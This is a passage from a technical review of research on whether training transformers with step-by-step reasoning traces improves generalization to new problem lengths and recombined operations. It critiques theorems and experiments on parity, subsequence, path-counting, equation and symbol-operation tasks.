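Their path-counting task shows how small this coverage is. Each question is a string of 0s and 1s marking forbidden and available positions. The training strings have lengths 20 and 40, and the test strings have length 30. There are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, binary strings of length 30. With five million training strings of length 40 and a single test problem, the formula gives a coverage of 0.47%. The theorem would guarantee only that traces reduce the divergence by about half a percent. But in the experiment, traces raised accuracy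 at length 30 from 21% to 81%.

The mismatch between coverage and accuracy is much greater for the subsequence puzzle. With 50 possible numbers and test lists of ten, five million training lists cover about 0.000000005% of the possible lists, yet the measured accuracy rose from 14% to 75%. The models evidently did something other than look up openings they had already seen.

The formula itself also has two problems. First, coverage falls as the number of test problems $m_3$ rises, but the chance that training covers one test problem cannot depend on how many others are in the test. Second, $k^{n_3}$ counts sequences of inputs, but coverage is defined in terms of sequences of states, and there may be far fewer of those. A list of ten numbers in the subsequence puzzle can produce only 115,975 different sequences of states, so five million random training lists would cover more than 99% of random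 test lists.

But this kind of coverage doesn't help a model much. The lists 3, 1, 4 and 9, 2, 5 both have the states 1, 1, 2, but having seen those states in training doesn't help a model that can't work out which new lists produce them. To get from the inputs to the states, the model needs a rule for a single step.

### A divergence that cannot fall

The inequality also conflicts with a basic property of the divergence. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the trace. The divergence over all three splits into two parts:

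$$D\bigl(P(x,y,z) \,\|\, Q(x,y,z)\bigr) = D\bigl(P(x,y) \,\|\, Q(x,y)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[D\bigl(P(z \mid x,y) \,\|\, Q(z \mid x,y)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The last term is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so adding a trace to each example cannot lower the divergence. If $D_{\text{trace}} \ge D_{\text{answer}}$ and $D_{\text{trace}} \le (1-c)\,D_{\text{answer}}$ for some $c > 0$, then $D_{\text{answer}}$ must be zero or infinite.

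In Wang and colleagues' setting, the divergence is infinite because the training data contain no problems of the test length, so every test question has zero probability in training, with or without a trace. Both sides of the inequality are therefore infinite. Their claim that the divergence with traces drops to zero at full coverage cannot hold for complete examples, because the training and test questions still differ in length.

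The proof's error is to set the divergence to zero for covered problems because their states match states from training. Matching states do not imply equal probabilities. The question is also part of the example, so a model that reads a list of 16 numbers before writing its first step has a different input from one that reads a list of ten.

One could save the conclusion by comparing only pieces of the traces, such as openings or single steps. Discarding part of each example can lower a divergence, so the rule above would no longer be an obstacle. But the theorem would then need a new proof, and a small divergence between pieces would matter only if success on the pieces led to success on the whole problem. Liang and colleagues' bound provides that link, and single steps are much easier to cover than whole openings. For parity, a step has only four cases, because the current bit and the input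 can each be 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues give a separate formula for traces with missing steps. If training omits $l$ steps and each omission lowers the probability of the correct step from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, the final accuracy is $(1-\varepsilon)^l$. Five omissions that each lower the probability by 10% would reduce accuracy to 59%. Wang and colleagues assume that each step depends only on the question and not on the steps before it, which is strange for a trace. They also assume that only one exact sequence of steps leads to the answer. The formula is reasonable only as a picture of how errors compound.

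### How much a trace reveals about the rule

When every step is familiar, a learner still has to identify the right rule. A reasoning trace can speed this up, because two rules that nearly always give the same answer may reach it through visibly different steps. Altabaa and colleagues quantify this with a measure they call CoT information.

Take a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules, each of which produces a trace and an answer for every question, and suppose the target $h^*$ is one of them. For a given error level $\varepsilon$, look at the rules that give the wrong answer on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the problems. The CoT information depends on the one that is hardest to tell from the target:

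$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h:\ \text{error}(h) > \varepsilon} \; -\ln P\bigl[h \text{ and } h^* \text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\bigr].$$

A bad rule matches the target on any one example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so it survives $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$. A union bound over the rules, like the one for short descriptions, then gives the number of examples that is enough to exclude all bad rules with probability at least $1-\delta$:

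$$m = \frac{\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

For answer-only training, the standard result has $\varepsilon$ in the denominator instead. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01. Answer-only training needs about 1,840 examples. If every bad rule writes a different trace on at least half of the problems, $I(\varepsilon)$ is at least 0.69, and 27 examples with traces are enough.

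$I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so under these assumptions traces cannot hurt. Their benefit ranges from nothing, when the trace is unrelated to the answer, to making one example sufficient, when the trace spells out the whole rule. Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on machines that read a string of ten symbols and accept or reject it, using the sequence of the machine's states as the trace. The theory predicted that each trace would be worth roughly 600 answers without traces, and in simulations the gain was between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. For a second kind of rule, which repeatedly computes a new bit from the previous eight, the predicted gain was only sixfold and the measured gain was about fivefold.

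The learner in these simulations picked at random among all rules consistent with the data. It could easily compute any rule and had no bias toward simple ones, so the simulations separate the effect of information from the other explanations. They don't show whether a model trained by gradient descent would benefit as much from the traces.

Training on traces can mislead a learner if no candidate rule can reproduce them. Suppose some rule gets every answer right, but no rule ever produces the trace in the data. If the learner minimizes errors on the traces and answers together, every rule fails on every example, so nothing favors the rule with the right answers. Answer-only training would find that rule. A language model could have a milder version of this problem if its training traces skip steps that it can't fill in.

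### Information about a changed test

The version of CoT information most relevant to shortcuts uses separate distributions for training and test problems. It depends on how often rules that give wrong answers on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the *test* problems match the target's trace and answer on the *training* problems. The number of examples needed has the same form as before, with this version of CoT information in the denominator.

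Answers alone can't rule out a shortcut that gets every training problem right, but a trace may. If the trace records the states, the rule that counts rises matches the target on only five of the six orderings of three numbers, so its chance of fitting 25 random examples is about 1%. If the trace records only the running maximum, it provides no evidence against that rule.

This is the closest that theory comes to the claim that written steps rule out shortcuts, but its weak point is the choice of candidate rules. A rule could write the correct states for lists of three and count rises for anything longer. It would match every training trace and still fail the test. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains even one such rule, the information is zero and the guarantee fails. A large neural network can presumably represent many of them.

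Altabaa and colleagues get a positive result for machines with finitely many states, with a guarantee that holds for test strings of any length. This is possible because such a machine uses the same transitions at every position and so can't switch rules after the third input. Suppose a machine reads one of $s$ symbols at a time and can reach any of its states within $\ell$ inputs. If the training strings are random and long enough, each one has a probability of at least $s^{-(\ell+1)}$ of passing through any particular transition, which is 1/16 for two symbols and $\ell = 3$. A machine with a wrong transition therefore soon writes a wrong trace.

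Parity is a machine of this kind, but the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on its states failed on unfamiliar totals. A transformer can compute the states by counting, which no two-state machine can do. The guarantee for machines therefore does not extend to networks that can reproduce a machine's behaviour on the training data in another way. The argument applies to transformers only if there is some further reason to expect training to favour a rule that works the same way at every position.

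### Problems that are hard to learn from answers alone

The remaining arguments do not depend on shortcuts. In one, answer-only training fails even on familiar problems because the learning algorithm cannot find the right rule. The standard example is a harder version of parity. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, half of which matter, and the learner is not told which half. The answer is whether the number of 1s among the bits that matter is odd or even.

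With 128 bits, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ possible choices of the 64 that matter. The parity of any wrong choice agrees with the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that takes the parity of 63 of the 64 correct bits still does no better than guessing. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are practically none until the network has all 64 bits.

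About 140 examples almost certainly rule out every wrong choice, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, can then find the right one quickly. The difficulty is therefore specific to learning methods like gradient descent and doesn't come from a lack of information.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate targets remove this difficulty. Their trace first gives the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then combines neighbouring results in pairs until one bit is left. For 128 input bits, 64 of them relevant, the trace has 32 parities of pairs, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally the answer. To learn a target of the first kind, the network has to find two bits among 128, and there are only 8,128 possible pairs. Each later target depends on just two earlier results.

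The proof shows that the number of updates needed to train a simple recurrent network by gradient descent with teacher forcing grows only polynomially with the length of the input. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the idea to transformers, the architecture used for language models.

Wies and colleagues then extend the result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the trace contains enough intermediate results. They combine this with the known result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some such functions for which no efficient algorithm trained on answers alone does noticeably better than chance. This is a stronger claim than the one about parity, because Gaussian elimination can learn parity from answers alone.

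The guarantee depends on small steps, because the resources required grow exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that each step uses. It doesn't fit the subsequence puzzle well in the format used so far, where the state of the sixteenth number can depend on all 15 earlier ones. A trace that wrote out each comparison separately would fit better, which is a theoretical reason to expect smaller steps to help. The network in the proof is also much simpler than a practical one, and training adjusts only one of its weight matrices.

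In all of these theorems, training and test problems come from the same distribution. The theorems predict that an answer-only model will be near chance even on familiar problems, whereas a shortcut typically works on familiar problems and fails on unfamiliar ones. The theorems therefore give a good reason to expect written steps to help, but no evidence that the steps help by removing shortcuts.

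### More steps of computation

A network may also have too few layers to compute the intended rule in a single pass. A transformer with six layers performs six rounds of calculation to produce a token. Each round handles all positions at once but uses the output of the round before it. If the model answers immediately, every chain of dependent calculations has to fit into those six rounds. If it first writes 50 tokens and takes each one back in as input, it can perform up to 306 rounds in sequence. Any chain longer than six rounds has to pass through the written tokens, so the trace needs to contain the results that later steps build on.

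Wang and colleagues apply this to compound tasks. They construct a four-block transformer that writes the complete trace for inputs up to any chosen length. The number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads do not grow with that length, although the sizes of the parameters may. The construction assumes that the network can find each step's dependencies and compute its state, so it applies only where single steps are easy. The existence of a suitable network also does not show that training can find it efficiently, as Altabaa and colleagues point out about earlier work on what transformers can compute with a trace.

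A shallow transformer can do the steps of some tasks in parallel, as it does for parity, so those tasks don't need many rounds of computation. Extra computation should help most on tasks where no parallel method fits into the available layers, and there it should help on familiar problems too.

Wang and colleagues' answer-only model solved 97% of familiar subsequence puzzles, including some with lists of 16 numbers, but only 14% of the test puzzles, which had lists of ten. The intended rule needs no more layers for ten numbers than for 16, so a shortage of layers cannot directly explain this drop. A shortage could explain the drop only indirectly, by leading the network to learn an approximation of the rule.

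In another task, the model has to recover linear equations from a few data points and use them to calculate a new value. In the two versions tested, answer-only models solved 39% and 49% of familiar problems, while models trained with traces solved 100% and 95%. A shortcut would still have worked on those problems, so much of this gain must come from something other than preventing shortcuts, such as easier learning, more information or more computation.

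## Experiments that change the length of the problem

Wang and colleagues compared answer-only training with step supervision on three tasks, including the equation task. In each task, the test problems differ in size from the training problems.

### Subsequences, paths and equations

The first task is the subsequence puzzle, with training lists of 4 and 16 numbers and test lists of 10.

In path counting, the question is a string of 0s and 1s. A walker starts just before the string, moves forward one, two or three positions at a time, and may land only on a 1. The answer is the number of different routes to the last position. The number of routes to any 1 is the sum of the routes to the three places before it. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the five positions have 1, 2, 0, 3 and 5 routes, so the answer is 5. Training strings have 20 or 40 positions and test strings have 30.

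The third task presents linear equations as word problems about animals. In one example, there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah and 12 condors when there are 3 cheetahs, and the problem is to find the number of condors when there are 5 cheetahs. The number of condors is three times the number of cheetahs plus three, so the answer is 18. The trace sets up an equation for each data point, solves for the two coefficients by Gaussian elimination and then substitutes the new value. Harder problems have more animals, and the numbers of variables and equations change between training and test.

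For the first two tasks, Wang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch. For the equations, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small pretrained language model from Microsoft. The table gives accuracy in percent. They call two versions of the equation task 21-43 and 21-41.

| Task | Answer-only, familiar sizes | Answer-only, new size | With traces, familiar sizes | With traces, new size |
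|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Path counting | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations 21-43 | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations 21-41 | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

At the new sizes, the models with traces scored at least 60 percentage points higher than the answer-only models on every task. The subsequence result is the most striking because the answer-only model had nearly mastered the familiar lengths. At the new lengths, it scored only 14%, far below the 44% that always guessing 4 would achieve.

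Wang and colleagues increased the answer-only training set to ten million examples for subsequences and path counting. Accuracy on familiar lengths became nearly perfect, but accuracy on the new length levelled off at about 30%. This is the pattern expected of a shortcut, and a lack of information alone can hardly explain it. However, they describe training sets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples in one place, show results for ten million in another, and do not give the size used for the main table.

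Models trained with traces needed far fewer examples. With 1,000 to 10,000 examples, full traces gave 55% to 75% accuracy at the new length, while models trained with fewer or no steps stayed below 40%. Wang and colleagues estimate that traces reduce the data needed by up to 80%, measured in examples rather than tokens. In their format, the trace for a list of 16 numbers is well over a hundred tokens long, while the bare answer is a single token. The reduction could therefore come simply from traces carrying more information, whether or not they remove a shortcut.

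### Leaving out steps and repeating conditions

Wang and colleagues varied the granularity of the training traces by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. Models trained on 70% or all of the steps did best at the new lengths, and those trained on 30% or 50% did clearly worse. The researchers conclude that finer traces lead to better generalization.

Omitting steps at random differs from using a coarser trace. A coarse trace might record every second state, and a model could learn to bridge that regular gap. When steps are missing at random, the model cannot predict which one comes next, and it may learn to skip steps itself. The scoring could lower measured accuracy further, because Wang and colleagues also check intermediate results and do not explain how they treat a skipped step. They first tried leaving out a fixed portion of the steps, which also reduced accuracy at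 new sizes considerably. Missing steps therefore seem to hurt accuracy, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of granularity.

The subsequence traces repeat the earlier numbers and states that each step needs, and the equation traces repeat the variables and current equations before using them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed these repeats from the equation traces and retrained the model. The last row for each version copies the answer-only scores from the main table.

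| Version and training format | Familiar sizes | New size |
|---|---|---|
| 21-43, trace with repeats | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| 21-43, trace without repeats | 43.6 | 12.6 |
| 21-43, answer only | 39 | 2 |
| 21-41, trace with repeats | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| 21-41, trace without repeats | 63.8 | 55.8 |
| 21-41, answer only | 49 | 12.6 |

On the first version, a trace without repeats was hardly better than no trace, even on familiar sizes, so the repeats evidently helped the model learn the task. On the second version, the model without repeats solved only 64% of problems of familiar sizes, but it lost just 8 points at the new size, while the answer-only model lost 36. A trace can apparently help a model apply what it has learned to a new size even when it has learned the task badly.

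Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention fading with distance until a computer's limited numerical precision can no longer register it. Their proof does not establish this, because they derive a bound that grows with distance and then replace it with a shrinking one based on "empirical observations". The explanation may still be right, but repeats also make the trace longer, which gives the model more computation.

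### Other explanations for the gap

The answer-only equation models failed on more than half of the familiar problems. They had mostly not learned the task, so their low scores at new sizes are weak evidence of a shortcut. The abstract's claim that answer-only models reach near-perfect accuracy on familiar problems is therefore wrong for two of the four columns of results. Accuracy on familiar path-counting problems is intermediate, at 83% in the main table. In that table, only the subsequence puzzle combines high accuracy on familiar problems with a large drop at new sizes.

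No version of the experiment gives the answer-only model as much computation as the model with traces. Adding filler tokens before the answer would not be enough, because each token still passes through only six layers and none feeds a result into the next. A fairer comparison would run the same layers many times before the answer, or feed hidden states back in as input. If such a model also failed on ten numbers, extra computation could not be the main reason traces work. If it succeeded, the original failure might have come from an approximation that the network learned because it had too few layers.

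For subsequences and paths, Wang and colleagues score models with traces more strictly than answer-only models. They judge an answer-only model by one token, the last before the end of the text. They also require a model with traces to get the intermediate results right, so that a lucky answer after faulty reasoning does not count. If only final answers counted, the models with traces would score at least as well as the table shows, and the gap would be at least as large.

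### Finding out which rule a model uses

These results do not identify the rule that the failing models used. An earlier version of the paper proposed a mechanism that first detects the list's length, but the experiments do not test for it. The direction of the errors is also unclear from the 14% score. A model that treated ten numbers as a short list and always answered 3 would score about 16%, while one that treated them as a long list would often answer 5 or 6. Listing the wrong answers would help distinguish these two cases.

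A more direct check changes the length without changing the answer. For example, appending 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 to a list of ten numbers between 7 and 50 gives it the familiar length of 16. None of the new numbers has a smaller number before it, so each has state 1 and the answer stays the same. If a model fails on the original lists and succeeds on the padded ones, its rule depends on length. Failure on both would be ambiguous, because random lists rarely end in such a long decreasing run and the unusual ending could itself cause errors. One could then pad the front instead, with six numbers in decreasing order that are all larger than those in the list, which also leaves the answer unchanged. For path counting, adding 0010010011 to the end of a 30-position string also lengthens the problem without changing the answer, because only one route leads from the old end to the new one.

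A sorting experiment shows why such checks are useful. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, using the same training data for every model and varying only the random starting weights. All the models sorted perfectly at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer from each trained model, accuracy fell to almost zero in some models and did not change in others, so the training had produced at least two different procedures. The models that needed both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, and the others did not.

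The longer lists also had smaller gaps between numbers, because the numbers were drawn from a fixed range without repetition. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the failing models could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even when the list was short. The models' procedure broke down on small gaps, which are rare among 16 random numbers, and this explains at least part of their failure on longer lists. A drop in accuracy at a new length can thus come from a rule that has nothing to do with length, and a test at the old length can reveal that rule.

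### Between and beyond the training lengths

Ten lies between 4 and 16, so all the positions in a ten-number list, and all the distances between its numbers, also occur in the training lists of 16. A test on 20 numbers would add positions the network has never processed, more numbers to search through and longer traces in which mistakes can accumulate. A test on ten numbers adds none of these difficulties, so failure on it points more clearly to something tied to the training lengths.

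Success at lengths between those used in training, however, proves less than success beyond them. A model trained on traces has already written the first ten steps for many lists of 16, so a list of ten differs mainly in that the question is shorter and the model must stop sooner. Even so, Wang and colleagues' model got a quarter of these puzzles wrong by their strict standard.

Stopping at the right point can be difficult in itself. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, tested transformers on simple string editing and on translation, and found that accuracy fell sharply when lengths differed from those in training, because the outputs kept to the training lengths instead of following the input. Training with traces does not prevent this. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models trained with traces on text of length 4 did very well at that length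 and worse the further the test length was from it. Some added or dropped tokens so that the reasoning was as long as it had been in training.

### Early scratchpad experiments

Most research on traces and length has tested problems longer than any in training. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the written steps a scratchpad. To solve 29 + 57 on the scratchpad, the model adds 9 and 7, writes down 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits.

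The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, their accuracy rose steadily with model size. As in the equation task, the answer-only models had not learned sums of the lengths they were trained on either, so their failure on longer ones is not evidence of a shortcut. The test also went only two digits beyond the training data.

Nye and colleagues took models trained on addition with scratchpads and retrained them to give the sum directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. If the steps had helped only by teaching the model more about addition, some of the benefit should have survived. The result therefore suggests that, to benefit from the steps, a model has to write them when it answers. The evidence is not decisive, because the second round of training could also have erased what the first had taught.

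Training on traces did not always reduce the amount of data needed, either. When trained on 374 problems that involved predicting the output of real Python programs, the answer-only model solved 10% of the test problems completely and the scratchpad model solved 5%. After Nye and colleagues added 17,000 programs written by the model itself to the training data, the scratchpad model rose to 17% and the answer-only model fell to 5%.

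Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested much larger changes of length. They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA language model on parity and on short programs that assign true or false to variables. The programs had 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in the test. Answer-only models were almost perfect at the training lengths but did rapidly worse as problems got longer, and increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference.

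Two of their comparisons provide more evidence about the rule than an accuracy curve can. In one, they shuffled the lines of each training program so that it could not be run in order. On longer programs, a model trained on the shuffled versions did about as well as one trained on the unshuffled versions. The model trained on unshuffled programs had apparently learned little that helped at those lengths beyond cues that survive shuffling.

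In the other, they fixed every parity string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect in that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the models count the 1s, as Liu and colleagues' transformers seemed to do. The subsequence experiment lacks this kind of check, which holds length constant and changes the quantity that the suspected rule relies on.

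They then added scratchpads. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the scratchpad lists the parity after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Step supervision alone did not prevent accuracy from falling sharply at greater lengths on either task.

When the string was longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even at early steps of the trace, whose positions were familiar. Padding the inputs to keep lengths and distances the same helped only partly. But when Anil and colleagues masked everything except the current bit and the previous parity, which were all a step needed, the models generalized perfectly to greater lengths. This suggests that the extra bits in the question caused more errors than the extra steps in the trace.

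These models had therefore learned how to perform a step but not how to find its inputs among more distractions. Liang and colleagues' bound allows for this failure, since it requires low error on the steps as they appear in the test, and predicting a step surrounded by 40 bits is a different problem from predicting one surrounded by 20. The failure also makes the benefit of repeating conditions in the equation traces less surprising, because the repeats put the inputs where the model can find them.

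Fine-tuning was partly responsible for the poor results on longer problems. Anil and colleagues also gave the largest LaMDA model a few short worked examples in its prompt, with parity rephrased as a coin that people flip or leave alone. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy stayed well above chance for up to 20 flips. A model fine-tuned with such examples in the prompt also did well on longer problems. On the program task, where the model was already poor before fine-tuning, including examples in the prompt during fine-tuning did not bring a similar improvement.

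### The format of the trace

Later experiments confirm that success at greater lengths depends heavily on details of the setup. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. This required the right combination of data format and position encoding (how a network represents each token's position), and results still varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), models were trained on parity with scratchpads at lengths 10 to 40. They did significantly worse on longer strings with more common position encodings than with a specially designed one. The traces were the same, so step supervision cannot account for the difference.

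*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes models trained on complete step-by-step solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested on sizes 8 to 10. Their success on the larger puzzles depended much more on the puzzle's structure than on the model's size.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) went further in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, redesigning the traces to address the difficulty of finding the right token. They trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. With ordinary traces, the models failed to generalize on parity, evaluating true-or-false formulas and tracking five objects through a series of swaps.

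For parity, Kraus and colleagues' new trace alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has one more entry than the input has 1s. The input 1101 gives even, odd, even, odd, and the last entry is the answer. The model never has to locate a particular bit, because it only compares two counts. With this format it generalized to twice the training length. For the other two tasks, they gave each input item its own marker and repeated the marker in the trace, which improved accuracy at greater lengths. On the swapping task, markers alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of each change of value improved the results further.

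On parity, a trace built on counting succeeded where the natural bit-by-bit trace did not, even though counting is the shortcut that Anil and colleagues blamed for failure in answer-only models. A good trace apparently has to use operations that a transformer performs reliably at any length. Kraus and colleagues report only the three best training runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy at the greater lengths, so their figures show what a format can achieve rather than how a typical run would perform.

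### Tasks where answer-only training did better

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that on some tasks reasoning traces made models worse at longer problems. They fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether logical statements are true or false, either directly or after writing a proof. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements that needed longer proofs.

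The statements came in four sets. The first allowed all the usual connectives and the second only "if … then". In the third, the task was to determine whether a given item appears in a long list joined by "or". The fourth used variants of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these variants can be extremely long. The table gives average results in percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 32-billion-parameter model for the first three sets and the 7-billion-parameter model for the last.

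| Statements | Answer-only accuracy | Accuracy with proofs | Proof attempts that never reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| "If … then" only | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Item in a list | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

On the pigeonhole statements, half of the proof attempts reached the length limit without a verdict. The answer-only model could not fail this way because it writes only a verdict. It correctly classified all the true statements and 81% of the false ones, so it was not just guessing the more common answer. Tong and colleagues conclude that traces help most when a task has many kinds of problem that each need few steps, and can hurt when it has few kinds that need many steps.

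In the "if … then" set, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14% of the longer test statements were. The answer-only model seems to have learned to favor "true", since it recognized just 27% of the false statements. The model with proofs made fewer of these errors. It recognized 80% of the false statements on which it reached a verdict, although its results varied a great deal between training runs.

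Tong and colleagues also repeated a version of Nye and colleagues' test, with a better control. They made two copies of each model already trained on proofs, then continued training one on answers only and the other on proofs, for roughly the same number of target tokens. On the first two sets, the copies that still wrote proofs had median accuracies of 82% and 57%, against 69% and 30% for those that answered directly. On the pigeonhole statements, a much smaller model scored 48% answering directly and 2% with proofs. Models that switched to direct answers lost the advantage of proofs on the first two sets, despite their earlier training, but also lost much of the disadvantage on the pigeonhole statements.

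## Experiments that recombine known steps

Some experiments train a model on a few operations and test it on new sequences of those operations. The model should handle them if it has learned each operation separately, but not if it relies on a shortcut tied to the training sequences. A model tested on longer problems may instead fail because of the length itself, since more text surrounds each step, which may be at an unfamiliar position.

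### Chains of operations on symbols

Liang and colleagues built a task called Atom-Task from strings of six Greek letters and five operations:

- Reverse puts the string in the opposite order.
- Substitute swaps α with β, γ with δ, and ε with ω.
- Duplicate writes each symbol twice in a row.
- Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats.
- Rotate moves the first symbol to the end.

Each question gives a string and a list of operations to apply in order. For example, starting from αγ, Duplicate gives ααγγ, Reverse turns that into γγαα, and Substitute gives δδββ. Each step of the trace records the string and the remaining operations, both before and after applying one operation.

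Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on three datasets whose problems total about 5,000 steps each. The first had 5,000 one-step problems, the second had 1,666 three-step problems, and the third had 833 three-step and 500 five-step problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training problems | Training format | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
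|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | With traces | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 step | Answer-only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | With traces | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 steps | Answer-only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | With traces | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Answer-only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

After training on three-step problems, the model with traces solved 79% of nine-step problems, while the answer-only model solved 5%. Liang and colleagues attribute the answer-only failures to spurious correlations, but they did not test for any particular one. Applying nine operations in a single pass takes more computation than applying three, which could explain much of the answer-only model's drop in accuracy. Testing on three-step sequences not seen in training would avoid this problem, but only 125 such sequences exist, and the 1,666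 random training examples almost certainly include them all.

The one-step rows help separate the possible explanations, because a one-step problem has no intermediate result and its trace therefore adds almost no information about the operation beyond the answer. Yet the model with traces solved 92% of three-step problems, compared with 11% for the answer-only model. This gap cannot be explained by extra information about the operations or by the removal of a wrong rule for them. The main difference is that the model with traces can apply a familiar operation three times, while the answer-only model has to work out the combined effect at once, which it never practised.

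Steps seem to get harder in longer chains, possibly because Duplicate doubles the string each time, so longer chains can contain much longer strings. If steps did not get harder, the model trained on three-step traces would solve about 98% of nine-step problems, since $0.993^3 \approx 0.98$.

### Leaving one operation out of the chains

In a stricter test, Liang and colleagues included one operation only in the one-step training problems. The training set had 4,000 of these problems and 1,000 three-step and five-step problems. They repeated the test for each of the five operations.

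| Operation left out of chains | With traces, 5 steps | With traces, 9 steps | Answer-only, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 97.1 | 87.1 | 30.3 |
| Deduplicate | 93.3 | 76.7 | 16.9 |
| Substitute | 90.7 | 70.7 | 21.4 |
| Duplicate | 84.8 | 66.7 | 17.2 |
| Rotate | 91.9 | 80.1 | 35.6 |

If all five operations are equally likely at every step, 33% of five-step test problems and 13% of nine-step ones do not use the missing operation. A model that failed whenever the operation came up could hardly score above those figures. The models with traces scored far above them, so they must have used the operation correctly in chains. The answer-only models scored about 33% or less on five-step problems.

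This is good evidence that traces let a model recombine steps. It does not show how much performance drops when the chains leave out an operation, because Liang and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the same mixture with all five operations in the chains.

### Keeping track of the current state

Liang and colleagues then used dots to replace the repeated input string and the list of remaining operations in each step of the trace, leaving the operation's name and the resulting string. Average accuracy across the five datasets fell from 97% to 96% on three-step problems, but from 85% to 68% on seven-step problems.

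They take this as support for their theorem on per-step errors, which requires the text before a step to contain everything the step needs. But the shortened traces arguably still meet that requirement, because the question lists all the operations and the previous step gives the current string. The model now has to count the operations it has done and find the next one in the question. So the difficulty is probably in finding information, as it was for the parity models that generalized once Anil and colleagues masked the irrelevant bits.

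Errors in the training traces did much less harm. In a variant of the three-step experiment, Liang and colleagues damaged 20% of the steps by deleting or replacing two of each step's four parts. Accuracy on seven-step problems was 91%, about the same as with clean traces.

### Word problems with different topics, lengths and answers

Liang and colleagues also tested two pretrained models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a larger set of mathematics questions with worked solutions.

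| Model | Before fine-tuning | With traces | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.5 | 39.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4 | 79.2 | 19.4 |

Answer-only training made the Qwen model much worse at these problems, presumably because it had been solving them by writing out steps and the fine-tuning trained it not to.

To create a shift, they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in one respect: topic, number of steps or size of the answer. For the number of steps, they chose problems with unusually many or few steps for GSM8K. For answer size, they chose problems whose answers fell in ranges rare in GSM8K. Accuracy with traces hardly changed, staying between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen.

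These results provide little evidence about shortcuts. Liang and colleagues report no answer-only models trained on the shifted data, so we can't tell whether traces made the difference. They also describe the test as a shift within one family of problems, because MetaMathQA and GSM8K are not independent sources. Corrupting one step in half of the training solutions lowered Llama's score by 1.5 points and Qwen's by 3.5, so here too faulty traces did little harm.

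### From D tasks to D^T tasks

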